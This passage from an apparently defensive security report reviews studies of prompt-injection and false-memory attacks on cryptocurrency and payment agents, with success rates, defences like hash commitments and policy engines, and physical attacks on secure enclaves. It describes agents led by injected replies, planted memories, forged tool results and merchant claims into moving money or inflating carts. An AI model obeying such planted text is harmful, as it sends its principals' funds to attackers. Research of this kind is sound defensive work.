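The wallet's tree used an assumed probability of 0.3 that an agent obeys hostile text if it receives any during the year. Several research groups have measured something similar by giving an agent a wallet or a payment tool, exposing it to hostile text and counting how often the attack succeeded. The success rates range from well under 1% to nearly 100%, largely because the groups tried different attacks and defined success differently.

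### A reply that moved real money

ElizaOS is an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) put the assets managed by ElizaOS agents at over $25 million. ElizaOS keeps the signing key in a plugin, away from the model. The model picks from a list of actions, and the plugin signs when the model picks a transfer. But no software outside the model checked whether the owner wanted the transfer.

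The researchers connected an ElizaOS agent to an account on X and to an Ethereum wallet, and told it to post and answer replies. One reply asked the agent to send 0.001 ETH, Ethereum's currency, to the attacker's address on a test network where the coins have no value. The agent sent it, and when the researchers repeated the request for the main Ethereum network, the agent sent real money.

Patlan and colleagues distinguish direct injection, where the hostile instruction is in the user's prompt, from indirect injection, where it is in outside data such as a web page. They treat the reply on X as outside data. The distinction is unclear for an agent that takes requests from the public, since anyone who replies could be a user.

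The researchers then wrapped the replies in markers and told the model to treat everything between them as data. This stopped the attack, but only until the owner made a genuine transfer through another channel. After that, no prompt-based defence they tried on X blocked the malicious request. ElizaOS stores conversations from all users and platforms in one database and feeds parts of that history back to the model, so a recent transfer apparently made another one look normal.

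### False entries in shared memory

An attacker can also write misleading history into an agent's memory. On Discord, the researchers sent the agent a message that imitated its stored conversations and ended with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and saved the whole message. Later, a user on X made a legitimate transfer request, and the agent sent test-network ETH to the attacker's address. The attacker had posted nothing on X.

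In a second version, the researchers assumed that the attacker could write directly to the memory database. They added an instruction to the memory of an agent for the Cosmos network, and the agent then sent a test transfer to the wrong address.

In the wallet's attack tree, the Discord attack is injection, since it takes only a message. The attacker in the second version controls a service the agent depends on, which makes it environment compromise. Locking down the database would stop only the second version. The Discord attack calls for keeping one user's history out of another user's transactions.

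### Model results from 2025

To measure how often such attacks work, Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a set of simulated blockchain tasks. In the main test, they ran 135 multi-step tasks and 564 attacks on four models under three sets of instructions. They counted an attack as successful if the agent achieved the attacker's goal in the simulation. The goals included buying the wrong token and changing a vote, so some successful attacks moved no money.

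Trading was the largest group, with 390 attacks in nearly every test. Its success rates were:

| Model | Injection through content, default instructions | Injection through content, security instructions | False memory, default instructions | False memory, security instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 55% | 95% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 22% | 96% | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 12% | 79% | 64% |
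| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.8% | 0.3% | 74% | 57% |

The third set of instructions told the agent to ask for confirmation before every transaction. Under these instructions, trading attacks that used false memories still succeeded 36% to 54% of the time, and GPT-4o completed only 11 of 78 harmless trading tasks, down from 68. Probably nobody was there to answer the agent's questions, in which case the results are weak evidence of how well confirmation works with a real user.

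The comparison between injected content and false memories is also somewhat uneven, because the benchmark gives the model its memories alongside the user's request, whereas injected content arrives in the output of a tool. An agent that recorded who had said what might resist false memories better. The test also starts with the false entry already stored and retrieved, and a real attacker would first have to make both happen.

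Training helped more than instructions did. The researchers fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen 2.5 14B, on blockchain tasks that included false memories. Out of 121 attacks on simpler tasks, the number that succeeded fell from 103 (85.1%) to 2 (1.7%). The attacks were fixed in advance, though, so this doesn't show how the model would cope with an attacker who kept rewriting the false memories.

These four models are outdated, and their rates are not a reliable guide for an agent built in late 2026. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already ignore nearly all the instructions planted in content. In later tests, some newer models showed similar resistance and others showed very little. A false statement of fact often worked where an order failed.

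### What a signed mandate proves

The clearest evidence comes from tests of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which records each purchase in three signed documents called mandates. In the coffee example, the principal would sign an intent mandate stating the goal in ordinary language. The merchant would sign a cart mandate listing the items and prices, and the principal's wallet would sign a payment mandate allowing a particular card to pay for that cart. The signatures show who approved each document and that nobody has altered it since.

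Valid signatures don't show that the agent had good reasons for choosing a cart. Suppose Bean & Byte offers one suitable subscription at $15 and another at $25, but its product page falsely says that the $15 one has been discontinued, so the agent picks the $25 one. The cart is accurate, the money goes to the right merchant and every signature is valid, because the false claim affected the agent's choice before there was a cart to sign.

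AP2's designers expected attackers to mislead agents. Their security document calls preventing injection infeasible and relies on limits in the mandates, such as a maximum amount or a list of permitted payees. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, found that one of the two sample shopping agents supplied with AP2, the one for purchases that a person confirms, leaves these limits empty.

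They tested that agent in an unmodified copy of AP2's reference software, with fictional users and cards. In each attack, a dishonest merchant added text to its product descriptions:

| What the text changed | What counted as success | Model | Trials | Success without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The account whose payment methods the agent looked up | The wallet gave the agent another user's card label | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% | Blocked |
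| The contents of the signed cart | The cart had an item nobody had displayed, a changed price or a wrong total | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% | Blocked |
| The choice between displayed products | The agent recommended the more expensive product | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% | Flagged for confirmation |

With so few trials, the rates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the 56% figure, for example, runs from 42% to 69%.

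Only the cart attack clearly uses injection to move money. A card label such as "Mastercard ending in 4242" is private information, but it isn't enough to make a payment. The attack on the agent's choice contains no instruction, so in the wallet's tree it is an authorised-but-harmful operation, like the fake reviews that make a bad merchant look good.

### Orders and false facts

Models also respond differently to orders and false facts. Recent Claude Opus models complied with an injected order to promote a product in only 3.3% to 4.4% of 90 scenarios, while two Grok models complied in 52.2% and 58.9%. A false claim that a product was the successor to a discontinued one succeeded in 71.8% of trials across 27 model versions. Louck and colleagues used different scenarios for the two kinds of text, so the comparison is only approximate.

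In the main test of false claims, all 17 versions of Google's models were vulnerable, at rates between 23.3% and 73.3%. GPT-5.5 followed the claim in 41.1% of trials and Claude Opus 5 in 1.2%. Opus 5 often checked availability with the merchant or suggested a third product. A model can evidently learn to verify a merchant's claims, but the owner of a payment protocol doesn't decide which models its partners use.

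Larger models were not reliably safer. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 61.9% of the time when its replies were complete. The model had at first seemed to resist every attack because a length limit cut off its replies before they named the product, and the scoring counted these as refusals.

How the text reached the model also mattered. Louck and colleagues tested a false claim on Google's consumer assistant. The claim failed in all eight trials when it was pasted into the chat, but the same sentence succeeded in all twelve trials when it was on a web page that the assistant fetched. A page without the sentence never changed the recommendation in twelve trials. A tester who only typed attacks into the chat window would have missed this vulnerability.

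### What the proposed defence stops

Louck and colleagues propose a defence for AP2 that mostly works without inspecting the merchant's text. The wallet protects card details by issuing a single-use token tied to the logged-in user, so the agent can't name another account. Software protects the cart by comparing each line with the listing the agent saw and rejecting any mismatch. In the tests, these checks blocked the first two attacks and didn't reject any legitimate purchases. Rewording the merchant's text doesn't affect the checks.

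They rejected none of the 68 carts that resulted from a successful false claim, because there was nothing wrong with the carts. For these cases, the defence asks the user to confirm any product that costs more than the cheapest one that fits the request. All 68 carts triggered this question, as did all 16 harmless requests in which the user wanted the more expensive product and had given no budget. The question didn't appear for 8 similar requests that included a budget.

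Louck and colleagues write that a stated budget removes unnecessary questions without reducing coverage. Under the rule they describe, however, a coffee buyer who allowed $25 would see no question if a false claim moved the agent from the $15 subscription to the $25 one. A budget limits the loss, but a merchant can still push the agent to spend up to that limit without triggering a question. When a question does appear, it helps only if the user reads it.

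The team also applied the limits from AP2's other sample agent to attacks that had already succeeded. A list of permitted payees rejected all 634 redirected payments, and a ceiling at the requested price rejected all 534 inflated ones. The ceiling allowed all 597 carts with an unrequested extra, because their total still matched the displayed total.

Adaptive attackers, who adjust their text to the defence they face, have defeated most published model-level defences. The text scanner that the proposed defence includes as a secondary layer had a similar weakness. Two models that received the scanner's verdicts and could retry got 79% of the cart instructions and 17% of the account-lookup instructions past it.

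### Payment agents in late 2026

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a much larger test, based on a public contest in which participants tried to talk a simulated bank's payment agent into forbidden transfers, for prizes of up to $5,000. The contest produced 4,371 attempts in 1,128 sessions. Uchibeke replayed them against 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with and without a policy engine that checked every transfer. His company makes the policy engine, so he had an interest in the result, though he has released the data.

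The main comparison covers three configurations in which the agent was allowed to pay only listed recipients. An attack succeeded if money went to anyone else. With the model alone, this happened in 140 of 76,842 evaluations, or 0.18%. With the policy engine, it happened in none of 69,297 evaluations, and 25,370 evaluations included a payment to a listed recipient.

The zero result is less impressive than the number of trials suggests. A program that rejects unlisted recipients should never let a payment to one through, so the test mainly shows that the program worked and that the agent had no way around it, not that the approved payments were harmless. In one configuration, 79% of the evaluations with the model alone contained a request to pay, nearly always to the approved recipient. The instructions allowed such payments if the paperwork was right, and Uchibeke did not judge whether any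 of them were legitimate.

The 0.18% may understate how often a determined attacker would succeed. The participants wrote their messages for the contest's own agent, and Uchibeke replayed them unchanged, so nobody could adapt an attack to GPT-6 Astra. Most of the prize money was also offered for a configuration outside this comparison.

The most effective trick by far was to forge a result from the tool that verifies recipients, as if the agent had already checked the payee. Participants used it in 103 attempts. When Uchibeke replayed the whole conversation, it worked in 111 of 1,441 evaluations, or 7.7%. With only the last message, it worked in 1 of 532. Like the false memories in ElizaOS, the forged result misled the model about what had already happened.

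Ghosh tested two newer Claude models, Opus 5.5 and a Haiku model, on a simulated blockchain. Each attempted ten wallet tasks, six of which contained an injection, such as an invoice with the wrong address. Most of the injections failed because the agent didn't follow them. Haiku reported trying to follow two, but a safety filter in the software that ran it blocked the calls. The attacks that succeeded used fake infrastructure, which looks like a legitimate way to do what the user asked. Twelve attacked episodes are too few to give a useful success rate, and the agents knew they were on a test network, which may have made them more careful.

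### Who decides what counts as success

Uchibeke counted actual transfers and also had two language models judge from the transcripts whether each attack had succeeded. Across all configurations, one model identified 99.1% of the confirmed forbidden transfers and the other only 64.4%, so relying on the second model alone would have meant missing more than a third of them.

*Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of connecting an agent to its tools, using a language model as the judge. In function calling, the agent's own software defines and runs the tools, while in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) a separate server runs them. The tools come from finance and health care, and the main worked example is a banking agent with a $10,000 transfer limit.

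Across 3,250 scenarios and seven models, 73.5% of attacks on function calling succeeded, compared with 62.59% of attacks on MCP. DeepSeek-R1 judged the outcomes, and its verdicts agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 300 cases, so they may be sound. The bigger problem is that "success" covered many kinds of harm, including leaked information and tools that stopped working. Some attacks also required control over the connection between the agent and its tools, which is environment compromise. The 73.5% figure therefore does not measure how likely hostile text is to get a banking agent to send money.

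Chained attacks, which compromise one part of the agent after another, succeeded 91% to 96% of the time. Gasmi and colleagues conclude that complexity makes attacks more effective. But in their model a chain works only if every stage works, so it can't succeed more often than its first stage does alone. The high rates must come from easier stages or a different way of counting success.

They also report that models with advanced reasoning were easier to exploit, whereas Patlan and colleagues found that stronger models resisted better. The two studies' attacks and measures differ too much for either result to refute the other.

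### From a success rate to a leaf

In the wallet's tree, injection has three leaves: the text arrives, the agent obeys it, and the policy engine permits the payment. Few of the measured rates fit the second leaf without adjustment:

| Measured rate | Where it fits in the wallet's tree |
|---|---|
| Patlan and colleagues, false memories, 36% to 96% in trading | The agent obeys, once it has stored and retrieved the false entry |
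| Louck and colleagues, altered cart, 56% | The agent obeys |
| Louck and colleagues, false claim, 73.3% | Authorised-but-harmful operation |
| Louck and colleagues, account lookup, 90% | Nowhere, because it moves no money |
| Gasmi and colleagues, 62.59% and 73.5% | Nowhere, because they mix several branches and kinds of harm |
| Uchibeke, 0.18% | The agent obeys, for messages sent directly and payments to unlisted recipients |

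None of these rates helps estimate the probability of the first leaf, because the researchers delivered the text themselves and it always arrived. How often a shopping agent encounters a hostile page depends on where it shops and how many people are attacking such agents, and a laboratory experiment can't measure either.

A measured success rate also depends on which attacks the researchers tried. Louck and colleagues improved the wording of their attacks over three rounds, using the same model throughout. Success rose from 32% to 60% to 90% for the account lookup, and from 14% to 34% to 56% for the altered cart. An analyst who stopped after the first round would have put 0.14 in the leaf for the altered cart, and a fourth round might have pushed the rate above 56%. A measured rate is therefore closer to a lower bound on a patient attacker's success rate than to an estimate of it.

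The model version matters just as much. The false claim succeeded in 23.3% of trials on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and in 73.3% on the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so a routine upgrade would have roughly tripled the success rate. Changing models can also stop an attack. In Uchibeke's replays of whole conversations, 73 of 2,809 attacks caused a forbidden transfer on at least one model, but none did so on more than five of the 14 models. The new model would have its own weaknesses, so the defender would have to retest after each change.

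For the third leaf, an average over different attacks can be misleading. Louck and colleagues tried four kinds of manipulation, which succeeded against the model 2,332 times. Under AP2's limits with a tight price ceiling, only the 597 carts with extras, about 26%, would have passed. But the limits would have blocked every redirected payment and let through every extra, so the 26% is the wrong estimate both for a thief who needs the money sent to a new address and for a merchant who wants to add extras.

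### Repeated attempts

The leaf is a yearly figure, so a rate per attempt has to be converted. For n independent attempts that each succeed with probability a, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

With Uchibeke's rate of 0.182%, a thousand attempts give 1 − 0.99818¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.84.

However, the attempts in the contest were clearly not independent. The 140 forbidden transfers came from 24 of the 790 sessions, and one session accounted for 67 of them. If the attempts had been independent and the sessions equally long, about 128 sessions would have produced at least one forbidden transfer. Differences in session length explain part of the gap, but a few participants had evidently found something that worked while most had not.

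Suppose 3% of attackers know a trick that works 6% of the time and the rest know nothing useful. The average success rate is still about 0.18%, but a randomly chosen attacker who sends a thousand messages has only about a 3% chance of succeeding, because 97% of attackers would fail however often they tried. When the rate varies between attackers in this way, the formula for independent attempts always overstates a randomly chosen attacker's chance of succeeding over several attempts.

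Even if each attacker is unlikely to succeed, a wallet that faces many of them is at risk. If 50 attackers try, each with a 3% chance of knowing a trick that works, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 0.78. The number of separate attackers is therefore a better measure of risk than the number of messages. This calculation assumes that attackers don't share tricks, but once someone publishes one that works, everyone can use it.

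The formula can also understate the risk, because an attacker who adjusts the wording after each failure has a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first, as the three rounds of the AP2 tests suggest. An attacker who plants a false memory may need to succeed only once, since the entry can redirect repeated payments until somebody deletes it.

For the wallet with a hardened key, injection is the most probable path only if the agent has at least a 0.2 chance of obeying an injected instruction at some point in the year. The experiments give values above and below 0.2. The chance could be well below that for an agent that runs a recent model resistant to injected instructions, faces few attackers and can pay only listed recipients. For an agent like the AP2 sample, with an older model and no limits in its mandates, it could exceed 0.2 on the first attempt.

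## Tests of protected keys and enclaves

ElizaOS agents and the simulated bank's payment agent sent money to attackers even though no one had stolen a signing key. Hardened key management protects against key theft, so one way to test its limits is to protect the key, let an agent read hostile text, and count the harmful signatures that still result. Sambrook and Sovio published such a test in August 2026, using agents that sign documents and software changes.

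### Five layers around a keystore

In early 2026, an email containing an injected instruction extracted a key file from an OpenClaw agent. The keystore leaves no key file to extract in this way. But it is still a confused deputy, since it signs any request that arrives through a valid session. A request contains the data to sign and a handle for the key, but no information about who originated it.

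Sambrook and Sovio therefore put four layers of checks in front of the keystore, which is the fifth layer:

1. The user registers the agent and the keystore in advance, along with the actions that the agent may take. An unregistered program cannot open a session.
2. Each conversation gets its own encrypted session token, with an expiry time and a maximum number of signatures. The token also records the user's request word for word before the agent reads anything else, and the agent can't change that record later.
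3. Ordinary code checks that the action is on the agent's list and that the session has signatures left. If the user has committed to a document, the code checks that the agent is asking to sign that document. It also marks any session in which the agent has fetched a web page.
4. A second language model compares the request with what the user asked for. A person must then approve any request that has no prior commitment or comes from a marked session. If nobody answers in time, the system rejects it.
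5. The keystore signs the requests that remain.

The commitment uses a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a document. Finding two documents with the same hash is practically impossible. Suppose a user has reviewed a software fix and wants the agent to apply it unchanged. Before the agent starts, the user's software registers the hash of the fix through a command the agent cannot call. If the agent later asks for a signature on anything else, the hashes differ and the code rejects the request in under a millisecond.

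If the user instead asks the agent to find and fix the bug, there is no fix to hash yet. The code can check whether the agent is allowed to sign something, but not whether it is the right thing to sign. The model-based filter proved unreliable, so the guarantee depends on a prior commitment or a person's approval.

### Results with and without the checks

The main test combined three signing tasks with four attacker goals, using injection wording from AgentDojo, a public benchmark. Each of the 12 combinations ran four times on each of three models (gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), for 144 trials with the full stack and 144 without it. The models had instructions to obey everything they read, so that their own caution wouldn't hide the effect of the checks. In the protected trials, the user had always committed to the right document in advance.

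| Attacker's goal | Trials in each mode | Successes without the stack | Successes with the stack | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get a different document signed | 72 | 16 (22.2%) | 0 | Hash check |
| Get another document signed before the main task | 36 | 2 (5.6%) | 0 | Hash check |
| Get the agent to reveal the key file | 36 | 8 (22.2%) | 0 | No key file exists |
| All goals | 144 | 26 (18.1%) | 0 | |

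The 18.1% rate has a 95% interval of 12.6% to 25.1%. It applies only to models that follow injections, because Sambrook and Sovio left out a fourth model that obeyed once in 48 trials. The three remaining models had different weaknesses. Qwen signed a substituted document in 11 of 24 trials but never revealed the key file. DeepSeek revealed the file in 6 of 12 trials and signed a substituted document in only 1 of 24.

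The trials without the stack used two set-ups. In the first two rows of the table, the key was already behind the keystore's interface, and only the other layers were off. Protecting the key did very little by itself against this kind of attack, and the attacker still got an unwanted signature in 18 of 108 trials (16.7%). In the third row, the unprotected agent could read an ordinary key file. Moving the key into a keystore removed that file and stopped the theft completely.

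### An upper bound for zero successes

Zero successes in 144 trials doesn't prove that the chance of success is zero. If each protected attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)¹⁴⁴. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of this result satisfies

(1 − p)¹⁴⁴ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 0.021, or 2.1%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives almost the same answer. Sambrook and Sovio report 2.6% because they use Wilson's formula for a two-sided 95% interval. With no successes, its upper limit is 1.96² / (144 + 1.96²).

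The 144 trials were not independent. Each of the 36 combinations of model, task and goal ran four times, at a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer every time. Counting each combination once raises the simple bound to about 8%.

Most of the protected trials also did little to test the checks, because the models would have obeyed the attacker in only about 26 of them, judging by the unprotected runs. With no failures in those 26, the upper bound on the chance that an obeyed injection gets through is about 11%. In a wallet's attack tree, this chance corresponds to the leaf "the policy engine permits the payment".

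These bounds matter less here than they would for a trained model, because the defence is a hash comparison and its code is better evidence than more trials would be. The remaining risk is a bug in the check or a way around it, and repeating the same 12 scenarios would probably reveal neither. The researchers also attacked the session layer directly, with 80 attempts to reuse old connections, alter tokens, change the recorded request or exceed the signature limit, and all of them failed.

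### Malicious tools and human approval

In another test, a malicious tool server supplied descriptions that told the agent to sign the wrong document. This attack counts as environment compromise in the wallet's tree. It worked in 17 of 27 trials without the stack. It never worked with a prior commitment, because the hash check doesn't depend on how the hostile instruction reached the agent.

The evidence for human approval is much weaker. When the user asked the agent to process an inbox without naming a document, the attack succeeded in 56 of 60 unprotected trials and in none of 60 trials that required approval. But nobody answered the approval requests, so the system rejected them all when they timed out. In a harmless version of the task, the test software approved every request automatically. Neither test involved a person deciding whether a request was genuine. Someone who receives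 many requests may well start approving them without reading them, and the prototype doesn't limit how many it sends.

The injection trials also ran on a keystore simulated in software, which has no physical protection. A real security chip passed the functional tests but took 341 milliseconds per signature, versus about one for the simulation. When 20 agents shared the chip, 67 of 100 signing requests failed because sessions expired while agents waited. The delay would hardly matter for the coffee buyer, but a group of trading agents would need more than one such chip.

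Sambrook and Sovio assume that the attacker hasn't taken over the operating system. The first four layers are ordinary software, so an attacker who controlled the operating system might be able to bypass them and request signatures directly. The same problem arises when a wallet's policy engine runs on the agent's host.

### From documents to payments

None of these tests involved payments, but Sambrook and Sovio suggest that a user could commit to a transaction's amount and recipient before the agent reads an invoice. That would work for a regular bill. The coffee buyer knows the merchant and the maximum price in advance, but the exact price and payment address come from the merchant's terms, which the agent hasn't read yet.

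A policy engine's price limit and recipient list restrict an attacker less than a hash does. A commitment to an exact document prevents the attacker from getting any other document signed, whereas a limit of 25 dollars allows every payment to a listed recipient up to that amount. A payment system would also have to make each commitment usable only once, because a second payment costs the principal money, while a second signature on the same document is usually harmless.

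The rule about web pages would be a bigger obstacle. A shopping agent has to read the merchant's page, and doing so would mark the session and send every purchase to a person for approval. This problem did not arise in the main test because the agents read local files, which don't mark the session.

### Remote attestation

Someone who rents an enclave relies on a machine that they will probably never see. Remote attestation provides some evidence about it. Suppose the principal wants to put the coffee agent's signing key into a rented enclave:

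1. The processor calculates a hash of the software that it loads into the enclave.
2. It includes this hash in a report and signs the report with an attestation key, which depends on a secret inside the chip.
3. Certificates from the chipmaker link the attestation key to a genuine chip.
4. The principal's software checks the signature, the certificates and the hash. If they are all correct, it sends the signing key to the enclave over an encrypted connection.

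An enclave uses its attestation key to prove which software it is running. An attacker who obtains that key may be able to use it to get the signing key, which is used to transfer funds.

A valid report doesn't show that the agent will make good decisions. If a web page misleads the agent, the hash stays the same because the software hasn't changed. An ordinary report also doesn't establish who controls the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of Ritual, a company that uses enclaves in its blockchain, gives the example of Google's protected virtual machines. Google publishes their firmware, so anyone with a suitable server can run it at home. The resulting report looks just like one from a Google data centre.

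### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025, three research projects showed why the location of the machine matters. Each used an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot. All three exploited the way server processors encrypt enclave memory. If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted result is the same. Someone watching the memory traffic can therefore recognise repeated values and, in some cases, work out a key. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), chipmakers accepted this weakness to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

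| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer standard |
| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Access | Physical access to the server | Brief or limited physical access to the motherboard | Physical access and a modified operating-system kernel |
| Enclaves affected | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP |
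| What the researchers obtained | An attestation key | Read and write access to SGX memory, which can expose attestation keys | An Intel attestation key, and signing keys from a virtual machine on an AMD processor |

WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic, while Battering RAM redirects it. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Battering RAM's designers as saying that the device behaves normally until someone flips a switch. Earlier work put the cost of equipment for watching memory traffic at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. Estimates of how long TEE.fail takes range from three minutes, in Schneier (2025), *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, to about 15 minutes, in the Ritual employee's post.

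Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel attestation key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With it they could sign reports for software that wasn't running in an enclave. They also extracted a key directly from an enclave of the Secret blockchain, which gave them the master key for the whole network. On AMD processors, they recovered keys for ECDSA, the type of signature that Ethereum wallets use.

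The researchers also attacked BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions. Flashbots, which develops BuilderNet, replied that the researchers had used a laboratory copy that doesn't represent the security of the live system. That is a reasonable objection to claims about BuilderNet, which admits only approved operators, but it is less reassuring for a service that accepts any machine with a valid report. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that the full TEE.fail paper lists ElizaOS among the projects that rely on Automata, a verification service that accepted a forged report in a test.

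### The chipmakers' replies and later fixes

In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its position that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and says it plans no mitigation. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update, a kind of software update for processors, could not change how its chips encrypt memory.

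Battering RAM bypassed the software fixes that had helped against an earlier attack, BadRAM, and its designers told SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update could fix the weakness. Intel pointed to an encryption feature on some Xeon processors that can provide additional protection. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. An older version of SGX for personal computers resisted this type of attack because the encryption changed with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance.

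The main response has been to check who controls the machine. Intel designed an ownership endorsement, in which a data-centre operator signs a certificate for each of its processors. The Ritual employee's post described the tools for this as unfinished, but Sakurai reported in September 2026 that Intel now ships them. AMD has a similar arrangement for cloud providers. The attestation reports of Amazon's Nitro system and Microsoft's Azure already identify the provider. However, Nitro does not encrypt memory and does not protect against an Amazon insider with physical access.

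Sakurai proposes a version that works with chips from several makers. An organisation signs a certificate for a chip's unique identifier, and the principal's software compares that identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. A key stolen from a different machine fails this check, because the chipmaker's certificate ties the key to that machine's identifier. The extra check took about five milliseconds in a prototype. Sakurai did not test the design against a physical attack, and it depends on the organisation keeping attackers away from its machines.

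Some attacks don't need an interposer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors, so guarding the memory slots is not enough to protect these chips.

### An agent in a rented enclave

If an agent's signing key is in a rented enclave, these attacks give an attacker two ways to steal it. Someone with access to the server could try to take the key from memory, as the researchers did with Secret's key. An attacker could also buy a server, extract its attestation key and forge a report that appears to come from the approved wallet software. If the principal's software accepts the report, it will send the attacker the signing key.

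The second route doesn't require access to the principal's machine. The signing key is only as safe as the least secure machine whose reports the principal accepts, so the principal should accept reports only from particular chips in trusted locations. Chuang and colleagues recommend a list of such chips as the stricter of two options. The other is to verify that the machine is in a secure cloud data centre.

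A policy engine inside the same enclave doesn't help once a thief has the key. If the enclave holds only the policy engine, an attacker may be able to change the spending limits in memory or pass off a fake policy engine as the real one. Either would be environment compromise. The attacks don't help someone who can only send the agent text, and the enclave still prevents the agent from revealing the key.

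The worked tree's estimate for the cost of stealing a hardened key was $200,000. Equipment for these attacks costs less than 1% of that, so most of the cost would be in getting to the right machine. Large cloud providers have armed guards and biometric locks, which could make an outsider's attack very expensive. For a small hosting company stealing from its own customer, or an employee with access to the server, the cost of reaching the machine might be close to zero. An analyst should estimate this leaf separately for outsiders and for the people who run the machine.

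### Splitting the key

Using several hosting companies can make theft more or less likely, depending on what each one holds. Every validator on Secret had access to the same master key, so one compromised machine was enough to expose it. Splitting the key avoids this by requiring a minimum number of shares for each signature.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent uses five hosts and that each has an independent 5% chance of being compromised in a year. If every host holds the complete key, the chance that an attacker obtains it is

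1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.226.

If the key is split so that any three of the five shares can sign, the attacker needs to compromise at least three hosts. The chance of that is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012.

The second figure is almost 200 times lower, but this depends heavily on the hosts being compromised independently. If there is also a 1% chance of a flaw that exposes all five hosts at once, the risk of theft with a split key rises to about 1.1%. Five enclaves on the same type of processor, or five hosts running the same wallet software, could easily share such a flaw. Using different companies, processors and software would reduce this risk.

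Requiring fewer shares makes theft easier but keeps the wallet working when some hosts fail. A wallet that needs three of five shares still works with two hosts offline. In Circle's two-share design, losing access to either share would stop payments.

Splitting a key among several parties doesn't prevent a confused deputy attack if the parties sign whatever the agent requests. It helps if each party checks the payment against its own copy of the rules, because an attacker then has to defeat several policy engines. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) describes agents on the NEAR blockchain for which several enclaves must all approve a transaction. If an attacker alters the software in one enclave, the others can refuse the transaction. But if all the enclaves use the same model and read the same hostile page, they may all make the same mistake.

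### Limits on the blockchain

A spending limit in the blockchain account, as in the worked tree, also binds a thief who has the complete key. The following comparison assumes that an attacker cannot change the limit and that the other three arrangements have no such limit:

| Arrangement | What key theft requires | What an attacker who controls the agent's host can do | What injected text can do |
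|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware keystore | Breaking into the device | Request any signature, unless a separate policy engine prevents it | Trigger any payment that the policy engine permits |
| Enclave | A physical attack or a flaw in the enclave | The same, unless the policy engine is inside the enclave | The same |
| Split key | Theft of enough shares | The same, unless the other parties check each payment | The same |
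| Limit in the blockchain account | Depends on how the key is stored, but the thief can take only what the limit allows | Take only what the limit allows | Trigger only payments that the limit allows |

The first three arrangements make the key harder to steal, while the fourth makes a successful attack less damaging. They can be combined, and a wallet with a large balance probably needs both kinds of protection. An account limit offers little protection if it has to be high enough for a trading agent. Splitting the key also helps little if every party signs without checking the transaction.

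### The TIVA proposal

Acharya combines several of these ideas in a design called TIVA. The principal gives the agent a signed credential that defines the agent's permissions. For a single purchase, the principal can also sign a mandate, such as permission to buy up to three units of an item from a named seller at $100 each before a certain date. A smart contract holds the money and releases it only if the payment fits the mandate. For routine spending, the principal can instead set a standing rule, such as 10 USDC a day for cloud services.

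Two further parts are zero-knowledge proofs and an optional enclave. The proofs, a cryptographic technique, would let the agent show that a payment is within the limit without revealing the limit. The enclave would hold the agent's key and attest to the agent's software.

A mandate resembles the commitment in Sambrook and Sovio's keystore study because the principal signs it before the agent reads any hostile text. Unlike the coding agent's checks, the mandate is enforced on the blockchain, so taking over the agent's host does not remove it.

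Acharya claims that a thief with the agent's key would gain no authority without the principal's credential. This seems too strong. The agent has to present the credential, so the design allows it to be stored with the agent, and an attacker who takes over the host could steal both. Under a standing rule, the contract doesn't require a new signature from the principal, so the thief could spend up to the daily limit until the principal noticed and revoked the agent's permission.

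Nobody has yet tested TIVA against attacks. Acharya analyzes its security qualitatively, by arguing how the parts should work, and leaves building a prototype and measuring its speed and cost to future work. Acharya also acknowledges that the agent could still do undesirable things within its permissions.

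## Incidents and field measurements

Attackers have already stolen money from several deployed agents, and these thefts show which attack routes people use in practice. The public usually learns how much was stolen before it learns how, partly because a blockchain records a valid signature but not how the sender obtained it.

| Case | Date | Money involved | Branch of the wallet's tree | Would a hardened key have prevented it? |
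|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker used the dashboard of AIXBT, an agent with its own wallet | March 2025 | 55.5 ETH, about $100,000 | Environment compromise | No |
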